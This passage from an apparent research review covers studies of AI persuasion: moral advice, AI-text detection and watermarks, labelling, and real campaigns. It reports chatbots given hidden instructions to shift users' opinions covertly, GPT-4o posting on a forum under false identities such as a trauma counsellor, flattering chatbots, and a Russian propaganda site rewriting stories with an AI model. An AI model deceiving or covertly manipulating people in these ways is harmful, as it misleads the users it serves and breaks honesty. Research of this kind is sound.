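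Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing an unpleasant dilemma welcome any advice that spares them from making the decision, and justify following it afterwards. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

The effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. The researchers excluded anyone who could not correctly identify the adviser and the recommendation, and those people had presumably paid less attention to the advice. In an earlier version of the experiment, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, only 767 of 1,851 participants passed this check. The later experiment gave everyone advice, so it can't show how far either recommendation moved people from the answers they would have given without it. It also doesn't compare AI writing with human writing, because ChatGPT wrote all the advice.

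A one-sentence recommendation may be enough to persuade people in an imaginary dilemma that they have no stake in. In the policy conversations, where many people already had opinions, the models that made more factual claims persuaded more.

### Good prose and sound judgement

The main objection to the rating studies is that a model can earn high marks for fluent, agreeable and persuasive prose even when its judgement is poor. Christian Terwiesch, who worked on the comparison with Appiah, told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery.

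Models' inconsistency supports the objection. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that would divert a trolley, killing one person to save others. It answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and otherwise mostly avoided a clear answer. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, answered yes 99.2% of the time. When asked about pushing the man off the bridge, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time. Someone who reads only one answer can't see this variation, and each answer may sound well considered.

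PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes two other weaknesses. People tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction, and the models studied did so even more. The models also favoured one answer, "yes" or "no", over the other, a bias that people did not show. Such a bias could make a model's advice depend on how the user phrases the question.

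Non-specialists may also be poor judges of depth. In the test of the GPT-3 model trained on Daniel Dennett's work, non-specialists gave a high rating to an answer about consciousness that experts on Dennett rated lowest.

One argument for trusting the ratings is that models still do well when researchers limit the advantages of style. Length doesn't explain GPT-4's win in the second survey by Howe and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues' alternatives were too short for much rhetoric. GPT-4 also compared well with Appiah after seeing a sample of his prose. In the moral Turing test by Garcia and colleagues, length, typos and the use of "I" affected whether people thought a human had written a text, but mostly didn't affect whether they agreed with it.

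These controls don't remove differences in tone, structure or confidence. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to the undergraduate comparison, takes the position in its title. Garcia and colleagues tried to change the style directly by having a model shorten davinci-002's answers and add typos. People then showed no preference between the AI and human answers in the hardest dilemmas, which the researchers took as evidence that linguistic quality matters. But davinci-002's original answers had no significant lead in those dilemmas either, so this evidence is weak.

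An experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows how hard it is to change style alone. They asked a model to improve the top Reddit replies with small edits that kept the original message and voice. Raters ranked these edited replies first overall, even above edited GPT-4o replies. However, the edits increased the average length from 113 to 317 words. Another version, edited in line with experts' suggestions, stayed at 120 words and came last. Raters may have preferred better writing, extra advice or more text.

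Another reply is that specialists like the AI texts too. The philosophers who scored GPT-5's alternatives used checklists, which makes a pleasant tone less likely to raise a weak answer's score. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians blindly rated GPT-4's psychological advice as comparable to or even better than that of experts in a Swedish newspaper column. Specialists' ratings are better evidence of quality than a crowd's overall impression, but they don't show that a model would give the same sound advice if someone asked again in different words.

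Clear writing is also part of good advice, since people can't use a wise answer they don't understand. But readers may not notice when a clear answer is wrong. Researchers could test this by adding a serious moral mistake to some of the AI texts, such as ignoring a person who would be harmed, while keeping the prose equally smooth. If ratings barely fell, they would be a poor guide to whether the advice is sound. None of the comparisons above included such a test.

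### Reasons to prefer human-written philosophy

Even a reader who can't fault an AI-written argument may have a reason to prefer a human one. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous), Schwitzgebel argues that knowing an expert wrote a text is evidence that it deserves attention. He thinks this would hold even if an AI had produced exactly the same words. Readers have little time and often can't check details outside their own field, so they use what they know about the writer to decide what to read and how far to trust it.

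Schwitzgebel doesn't think an expert's approval of an AI draft is enough. Once a sentence is on the page, it is easy to accept a word that is only roughly right. Experts also choose words for reasons they may be unaware of, so they may not notice what a draft has lost. He wants journals to reject AI-written submissions, though he doesn't want philosophers to reject all use of language models.

The argument depends on his claim that human experts think better than language models. The studies of advice provide some evidence against it, but they used texts of a few hundred words at most and mainly non-specialist readers. None of them tested whether models can sustain an original argument over many pages, as a philosophy article must. If models improve at that, readers will be able to infer less about an article's quality from knowing that a human wrote it.

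In the comments, Dale E. Miller accepts that human authorship is useful evidence about an unpublished paper found online. But he thinks publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that the author's identity then matters much less. Another commenter replies that papers vary greatly even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more than any reviewer. Miller agrees about authors he respects, but doubts that an unknown human author deserves much more attention than an AI. His point seems right, and it narrows Schwitzgebel's argument, which works best for authors whose record the reader knows.

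Matthew Braham asks whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would be worth reading if an AI had found it. Mathematicians would clearly have reason to read it, but they can check a proof step by step, whoever wrote it. Philosophers often disagree about whether an argument works even after years of discussion, so they have more use for indirect evidence such as the author's expertise.

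Some readers say AI has already changed how they read. One commenter used to assume that a difficult passage would make sense with enough effort, but no longer assumes this when Claude wrote the passage. Human authors also write nonsense, but a reader who knows an author's earlier work can guess how likely that is.

Eli Alshanetsky agrees that an expert's choice of words has value but objects to making human authorship a condition of publication. Editors have no public way to verify who wrote a paper, so they would have to rely on authors' promises and their own suspicions. He fears that authors would then need an established reputation or a style that the right people recognise as human, and that anonymous review would suffer.

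## Whether readers and software can recognise AI text, and what labels do

Journal editors can now use software to check fairly reliably whether a person wrote a submission. Most readers can't tell on their own, although some people who use language models for their own writing are very good at it. People often think less of a text when they learn that an AI wrote it, but it usually persuades them almost as much.

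### What readers can tell

Readers already had trouble recognising text from GPT-3. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people tweets on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth, drawn from a set of 220, half written by Twitter users and half by GPT-3. People judged 63% of both kinds to be human, so they recognised only 37% of GPT-3's tweets as AI. They seem to have seen no difference and leaned towards answering "human". By the end of the quiz, before seeing their results, they had also lost much of their confidence that they could spot AI text.

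People were better at judging whether the tweets were true. They recognised 84% of GPT-3's accurate tweets as accurate, compared with 72% of the human ones. They mistook 11% of GPT-3's false tweets for accurate ones, compared with 8% of the false human tweets.

Ordinary readers don't seem to have improved since then. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts, using six families of models, and found that people could not tell AI text from human writing. Professionals often do little better. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a test in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones (guessing would give 50%).

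People who often use language models for writing are much better at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge whether English non-fiction articles were written by AI or humans. Half were written by AI. On the first 60 articles, four people who never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than guessing. Five people who often used models for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and flagged only about 3% of the human ones. None of them had received training or feedback.

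These five then judged 240 more articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or "humanised", meaning they had told the model to avoid typical signs of AI writing. The majority verdict was wrong on only one article out of 300. Individuals were less reliable. One caught 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the humanised ones.

The practised readers looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The others tended to take any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. Russell and colleagues first found one person who was excellent at detecting AI text and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so the result shows how good practised readers can be, but not that everyone who uses ChatGPT for writing is this good.

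In all these tests, researchers also tell people to look for AI text, which no one tells a person reading a leaflet. In the moral Turing test by Aharoni and colleagues, hardly anyone suspected that a computer was involved until the researchers mentioned one. After that, people usually identified the computer's passages.

### Software that detects AI authorship

Some detectors are trained on large collections of human and AI text. One of the best is Pangram, a commercial product. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) compared it with general-purpose models that were just given a text and asked to judge who had written it. They asked separately about the prose and the ideas, because a person may write up an AI's ideas or have an AI write up their own.

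The table shows how often four detectors correctly identified who wrote the prose in a sample of 860 documents. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open model.

| Who wrote the text | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Pangram 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, with their own ideas | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% | 100% |
| A person, with an AI's ideas | 100% | 100% | 76.0% | 96.0% |
| An AI, with its own ideas | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 96.5% |
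| An AI wrote or edited the text, with a person's ideas | 81.2% | 78.6% | 61.9% | Not scored |

The scores in the last row are lower partly because of how the researchers defined AI prose. They included any human text that had passed through a model, and the lightest edits in one of their collections changed only about 2% of the words. They did not score Pangram on these texts because it uses a threshold for the amount of editing.

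General-purpose models have improved quickly at recognising AI text. GPT-4o, from 2024, classified the prose correctly only 55% of the time on the same sample. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but the finding that general-purpose models match Pangram, some at a fraction of the price, does little to help the company.

A detector that flags human writing as AI is of little use to a teacher or an editor. Among 9,687 human documents in English, Pangram flagged none as AI and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. When a test finds no errors in n texts, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n, which is about 0.03% for Pangram. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no false alarms, but it used only 200 human texts, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

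*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) gives further evidence that Pangram rarely flags human text by mistake. Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, chosen so that any flags would almost certainly be mistakes. An open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or 7.9%. Pangram caught 71% of AI texts in languages other than English and the open detector caught 36%, so both would miss many of the texts in a foreign-language campaign.

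How users read a detector's verdicts also affects the number of false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms when it counted only essays that GPTZero, another commercial detector, labelled "AI". The rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the commercial detector Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text.

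Some detectors miss most AI text that has been deliberately disguised. Russell and colleagues tested detectors on humanised o1-pro articles, though only 30 of them. Pangram caught 90%, GPTZero 47% and Binoculars, an open detector, 7%. The test used early 2025 versions of the detectors.

The same ability in language models threatens anonymous review. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous, never-published reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. It named the correct reviewer for 55% of them, without web access or a list of candidates. An editor could therefore use the same model to check whether a person wrote a submission and, often, to identify that person.

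### How many flags are correct

A detector's accuracy doesn't directly tell a user how far to trust a flag. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all the texts that AI wrote:

share of flags that are correct = (base rate × share of AI texts caught) ÷ (base rate × share of AI texts caught + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose AI wrote 5% of 10,000 texts, and a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It flags 450 of the 500 AI texts and 95 of the 9,500 human texts, so about 83% of its 545 flags are correct. If it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts instead, it would flag 475 of them, and only about 49% of its 925 flags would be correct.

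| Texts written by AI | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 49% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 5% | 97% | 0.01% | 99.8% |

The last row uses figures close to those of the best detectors on English text. Even at those error rates, a university that checked 100,000 essays, 95,000 of them written by students, would wrongly flag nine or ten. A flag is a good reason to look more closely, but somebody should still ask the student about the essay.

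### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model adds as it writes. In one well-known design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Software with the key can later count the words that came from the favoured half. An unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 of them, and fewer than one in 10,000 such texts would contain 130 or more by chance.

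Russell and colleagues point out that ordinary detectors work on any text, while watermarking needs the cooperation of the company that provides the model. A propagandist can use an open model that adds no watermark, or weaken a watermark by having another model rewrite the text. Finding a watermark is good evidence that an AI was involved, but its absence is only weak evidence that a human wrote the text.

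### Software that detects persuasion

A moderator looking for propaganda may care more about whether a text is trying to persuade people than about who wrote it. Modzelewski and colleagues built a test collection, Persuaficial, to find out whether persuasion is harder for software to detect when an AI wrote the text. It contains about 65,000 AI texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

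The researchers started with human passages that annotators had marked as persuasive or not. The English ones came from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and the ChangeMyView forum. Four models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) then produced new versions of each persuasive passage in four ways:

- paraphrasing it, with the same meaning and strength of persuasion
- rewriting it so that the persuasion was subtler and harder to detect
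- rewriting it so that the persuasion was more intense
- writing a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary (open-ended)

The same four models also served as detectors, classifying each text as persuasive or not without being given any examples. The table gives their average F1 score out of 100.

| Source texts | Human | Paraphrased | Subtle | Intensified | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
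| English news | 75 | 73 | 54 | 81 | 86 |
| English diplomats' posts | 75 | 74 | 59 | 78 | 82 |
| English forum posts | 65 | 66 | 58 | 67 | 69 |
| German | 75 | 75 | 56 | 85 | 91 |
| French | 77 | 77 | 56 | 84 | 89 |
| Italian | 77 | 76 | 55 | 84 | 89 |
| Polish | 76 | 75 | 59 | 84 | 89 |
| Russian | 74 | 73 | 54 | 81 | 87 |

In all six languages, paraphrased persuasion was about as easy to detect as the human originals, and open-ended and intensified persuasion were easier to detect. Subtle rewriting lowered the English scores by an average of 20%, but the drop varied widely between detectors. GPT-4.1 Mini's average English score fell from 71 to 46, while Gemini's fell only from 72 to 65.

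About half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a program that labelled every text persuasive would score 67. The detectors may therefore have had hardly any skill on the forum posts. The researchers also produced AI versions of only the persuasive passages, so all the non-persuasive texts were human-written. A detector that treated a typical AI style as a sign of persuasion would have scored higher in the open-ended test as a result.

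A low score for subtle texts could also mean that the rewriting had removed the persuasion, leaving nothing to detect. The researchers' check of 400 texts suggests this is not the full explanation, because annotators nearly always agreed that the texts were still persuasive. But nobody measured whether the subtle versions changed readers' minds, so it is unknown how much persuasive effect, if any, a propagandist would have to give up to avoid detection.

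Modzelewski and colleagues also compared 196 linguistic features in 1,500 English passages and their AI versions. They measured each difference with a paired form of Cohen's d, which divides the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. With nearly every model and method, the AI versions had more varied content words (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), less repetition, and more commas and dashes. They also had fewer function words, such as articles and pronouns, and fewer inverted sentences.

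For GPT-4.1 Mini, the paired d for variety of content words was 0.82 in paraphrases and 1.41 in open-ended texts. Length may explain part of the open-ended figure, because short texts repeat fewer words and these were the shortest, at 65 words on average. Length can't explain the figure for paraphrases, which were longer than the originals.

Other differences depended on the instructions. Intensified texts used more comparatives and superlatives, such as "more" and "best". Subtle texts used "might" more often and tended to use plain statements instead of exclamations and rhetorical questions. Open-ended texts contained more commands. The researchers did not try to separate features of AI persuasion from features of AI writing in general, so a program that relied on these features might only be detecting AI authorship.

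### Labels and readers' opinions

Readers often rate the same text lower when it carries an AI label, as they did with Karinshak and colleagues' vaccination messages. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment on arguments in which the gap was especially clear when the other label named a human expert. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that AI labels lowered trust even in headlines that were true or written by people, because readers assumed that AI had written them entirely.

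Part of the gap may come from a preference for human work. In one experiment, GPT-4 and ten professional writers from a leading consulting firm wrote short advertisements and campaign messages, such as appeals to recycle. Some texts were written by a professional or GPT-4 alone, while for others one decided the final text after seeing the other's draft. About 1,200 people then rated the texts, either with no information about their source or after being told exactly how each was produced.

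People who knew that a professional had written a text alone were willing to pay roughly 20% more for it than people who didn't know. They also rated the campaign messages as slightly more convincing. Knowing that GPT-4 had written or helped with a text made no significant difference, so people favoured human work but showed no sign of penalising AI. Even with that advantage, the professionals' texts did no better than GPT-4's.

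A survey that compares only "human" and "AI" labels can't separate the two explanations. It also needs a group that sees no label. Most human text would appear without a label if the law required labels only on AI text.

Labels seem to matter more for pictures than for text. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-made images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. This may be because a picture often serves as proof that something happened, and learning that it is artificial removes that proof, whereas an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it.

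### Labels and changes of mind

The best evidence is that an AI label changes the persuasive effect of a written argument very little. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author.

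Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. It rose 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label, though the plausible range for this difference is from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. The label could therefore have reduced the effect by almost a fifth, but probably not by more.

Readers' views moved 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that was also not significant. Among people who believed the label, the gap was 1.8 points and close to significance (P = 0.06), so crediting a message to a human expert may help a little. The AI label called the model an "expert", and a plainer or more sceptical label might have a larger effect. The participants were also familiar with AI text. The messages relied on evidence, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels could matter more for personal or emotional appeals.

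A further problem with labelling chatbots is that people usually already know they are talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell them. Just before that, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a notice on 1,500 UK adults, who chatted with a persuasive model about a policy. Opinions moved 12.6 points without a notice and 13.1 points with one. Nearly everyone remembered the notice, but at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without it, knew they were talking to an AI.

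The 12.6 points may overstate the chatbot's effect because no group had a neutral conversation. The lack of a neutral conversation doesn't affect the comparison between groups. After adjusting for topic and earlier opinions, the researchers could rule out an effect of the notice larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

### Believing that a chatbot is human

To test how knowing that they are talking to an AI affects people, researchers have to make some participants believe that the model is a person, and studies that do this have had conflicting results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs held by 955 people. It reduced belief by about the same amount whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as an "expert". However, this was a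 fairly weak test, because only 45% of the people in the expert group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method for COVID-19 conspiracy theories and got a different result. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were debating an AI and by 13.8 when they thought it was a human. People saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the difference.

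The study excluded 87 people from the human group, roughly a third of the original group, because they doubted that their partner was human. Those excluded were similar to the rest in age, education and initial belief. But people who accept a false story about their partner may also accept other things more readily, and the AI group was not filtered in this way. The true difference could therefore be smaller than 5.9 points.

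*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports the opposite effect. People discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a partner who argued against their view. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people thought they came from another participant. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies had described AI as having no real opinions or only fixed ones, so there seemed little point in trying to change its mind.

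The debates that Salvi and colleagues ran with GPT-4 give this idea some support. About 75% of people who faced the model recognised it as an AI, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, and those who thought their opponent was an AI shifted their opinions more. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, so some people may have decided their opponent was an AI because it argued well.

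Ballot and colleagues also measured how much people argued back and found no clear difference; if anything, people argued back slightly more with the AI. Perhaps people will concede an argument about exercise to a machine because little depends on it, but will defend a belief about their health against anyone, and then care more about whether the other side is neutral. Researchers could test this by including both kinds of topic in one experiment.

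### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same AI notice along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it to change the person's opinion and to hide that goal. Opinions moved only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups. People in this group argued back more in their heads, found the chatbot more manipulative, and thought worse of the campaign behind it.

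Everyone in the experiment had been told that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so they already knew its general purpose. The instruction to hide the goal may have put people off more than the goal itself, but the notice included both, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The notice's effect might also fade once people have seen many such notices.

Other warnings have been less effective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested notices telling users that a chatbot was flattering them. The notices slightly lowered users' trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

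## Whether test results carry over to real campaigns

The large effects in paid experiments shrink a great deal in ordinary life, because most people never see the message or see too little of it. So far, AI's clearest benefit to a real campaign has been helping it publish more text.

### What a paid survey supplies

People in a paid study have agreed to spend about ten minutes on whatever the researchers show them, and they answer the chatbot because that is the task. A campaign has to get that time from voters who are working, driving or watching something else, and who can delete its text messages. Researchers also usually ask for opinions within minutes, before an opposing campaign or a sceptical friend can respond.

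A rough formula for what a campaign achieves is:

people persuaded = people reached × share who engage × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Meta ad that invited people to chat with a bot and offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. In the paper's survey experiment, a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points, of which 5 points (38%) remained a month later. With these plausible values, a campaign that showed such an ad to a million people would have persuaded 1,000,000 × 0.009 × 0.13 × 0.38, or about 445 people, a month later. If everyone had engaged, as they do in a survey, the number would be about 49,000.

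Doubling either the model's persuasiveness or the number of people an ad gets to chat would only double the 445. The formula also assumes that people who respond to an ad are as easy to persuade as people in a survey, but Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that the survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage.

### Cost per persuaded voter

The same study compared the cost of persuading people with chatbots and with video ads:

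cost per persuaded voter = cost per view or conversation ÷ lasting effect

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users found through a Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, users of the paid-survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

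Simon cites almost the same range, $48 to $75, from the later journal version.

The chatbot's advantage depends on assuming that its full effect would carry over to a real campaign, while only 1% of a video ad's effect would. In the experiments, chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would survive outside a survey, then used the lowest answer, 1%, instead of the median, 14%. With the median, an ad would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. Cutting the chatbot's effect to 14% as well would raise its cost to between about $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. A smaller cut may be right for the chatbot, because people who choose to chat are probably more attentive than people waiting for an ad to end, but some cut seems necessary.

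Also, a "persuaded voter" here means someone who has come to support a policy, which may not change how they vote. The cheapest method can't grow much because it uses Prolific, which has about 110,000 active users in the US. Talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500.

### A persuasive chatbot in everyday use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot,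 and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

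The chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. This happened even though the researchers chose a topic related to jobs and money, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and added features that encouraged talk about the economy.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Adjusting for people who never received a persuasive message doubles the estimate to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The messages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat.

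Fading probably matters too, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. This group was not random, so the figure is only suggestive.

A company could instruct its chatbot to push harder, but users rated even this mild version as more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The experiment tested only hidden instructions, so a model trained specifically for persuasion might do better. It also covered only one issue, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people already have firm views.

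### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that DC Weekly, which looked like an American news site, was part of a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had already collected its articles, which let them study what happened when real propagandists adopted AI (*Generative propaganda*, 2025).

Until 20 September 2023, the site copied stories almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. After that, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators left some of the model's notes in the published articles, including a statement that the text favoured Republicans and Trump.

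After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. Wack and colleagues left out the last two months before the switch, when output had dropped, because including them would have exaggerated the increase.

They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, using a measure called entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of an article devoted to a given topic, and the sum runs over all 28 topics. An article about a single topic scores 0. The researchers calculated entropy for each article and then averaged the scores. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that individual articles mixed more topics. A site with 28 single-topic articles, each on a different topic, would still score 0.

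There is better evidence that coverage changed. The site began using Russian-language sources, which the AI translated, and mainstream American stories, which it rewrote with the desired slant. The average score for mentions of guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers adjusted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel, an important check because Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks after the switch.

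To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Articles from both periods clearly raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people found the site about equally credible in both periods. This fits the earlier experiment on propaganda written with GPT-3, although ten articles from each period are too few to rule out a modest difference.

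A sudden switch like this is informative because the site and its apparent aims stayed the same. The propagandists also chose the tool themselves and used it as they wanted, which no laboratory experiment can reproduce. But the switch was not randomly assigned, so other changes could explain what followed. The operators changed their sources at the same time, and they may also have hired staff or received more money. The drop in output just beforehand may reflect a wider reorganisation. Comparing the site with a similar one that never adopted AI would have helped to separate the effect of AI from these other changes.

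The study also can't show how many real readers changed their minds, because its evidence on persuasion comes from another paid survey. One of the operation's false stories, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress. The operators had crafted such stories carefully. Most of the other articles were probably there to make the site look like a real newspaper, so cheap AI text can help a propaganda campaign even if it persuades nobody.

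### The dispute over missing effects

In autumn 2026, several writers asked why AI that beats expert persuaders in experiments seems to have had so little effect outside them. They accept Hackenburg and colleagues' results but disagree about what those results mean. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if these models were superhuman persuaders, the effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use them. Tadepalli calls the studies "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants volunteer their attention and may not hold their views strongly.

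The best evidence on whether test results carry over comes from campaign texting. In one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the AI chatbots. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand targeted voters.

The election results are weaker evidence. Tadepalli notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Republicans lost heavily and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But AI-generated ads differ greatly from the conversations in the experiments, and Republicans might have done even worse without them. The polls would also have already reflected any persuasion months before the election.

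Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, and many faked engagement by having ChatGPT reply to their own posts. This is good evidence that access to a fluent model doesn't guarantee an audience. However, the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and a successful one might be harder to find.

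*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes persuading people in experiments from persuading them in the world. Linch's best guess is that AI's overall skill at persuasion is somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional. Overall skill covers much more than winning a text conversation, including building relationships, deceiving people and influencing large audiences. An AI could therefore beat a canvasser in a ten-minute chat and still be a mediocre persuader overall. The guess is hard to test because it rests more on a general impression of AI's effects in the world than on experiments.

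Linch also describes a case in which AI did better outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on ChangeMyView, where its accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of users did. The same model had scored at about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test that used paid raters. The two tests measured different things, and some of the model's forum posts included false claims about identity, such as being a trauma counsellor. Still, the forum's readers were real users and unpaid. They go there to have their views challenged, though, so the experiment did not test whether AI can get people's attention.

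One reply to the sceptics is that influence may be real but hard to detect. Velez and colleagues needed a randomised experiment with thousands of people to find a shift of about 1 percentage point, and they point out that an effect of that size could matter in a close election. Nobody could detect it from the election result alone. This reply can explain why small effects go unnoticed, but it would be much harder to miss a technology that was swaying huge numbers of voters.

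Cheaper text can also help a campaign even if it is no more persuasive, because the campaign can spend the savings on getting attention. After DC Weekly was exposed, its operators quickly set up several similar sites.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that a growing number of midterm campaigns were trying chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations a day. One candidate who used them described himself as "pretty against AI". But wider use may not bring more influence. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the political texting industry expect AI to transform campaigns, while others think political texts are annoying and AI won't improve them.

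Voters could also solve the attention problem by asking chatbots about politics themselves, but this still seems rare. According to figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting.

### What would settle the dispute

Campaigns could settle part of the dispute by running their own randomised trials, but the obvious design, which compares everyone who was sent a text with a control group, would need a very large sample. If 1.7% of voters reply to a chatbot and its lasting effect on them is 5 points, the average effect across everyone who received a text is only 0.085 points. Detecting that would take roughly 5.4 million people in each group, according to the sample-size formula given earlier and assuming support of about 50%.

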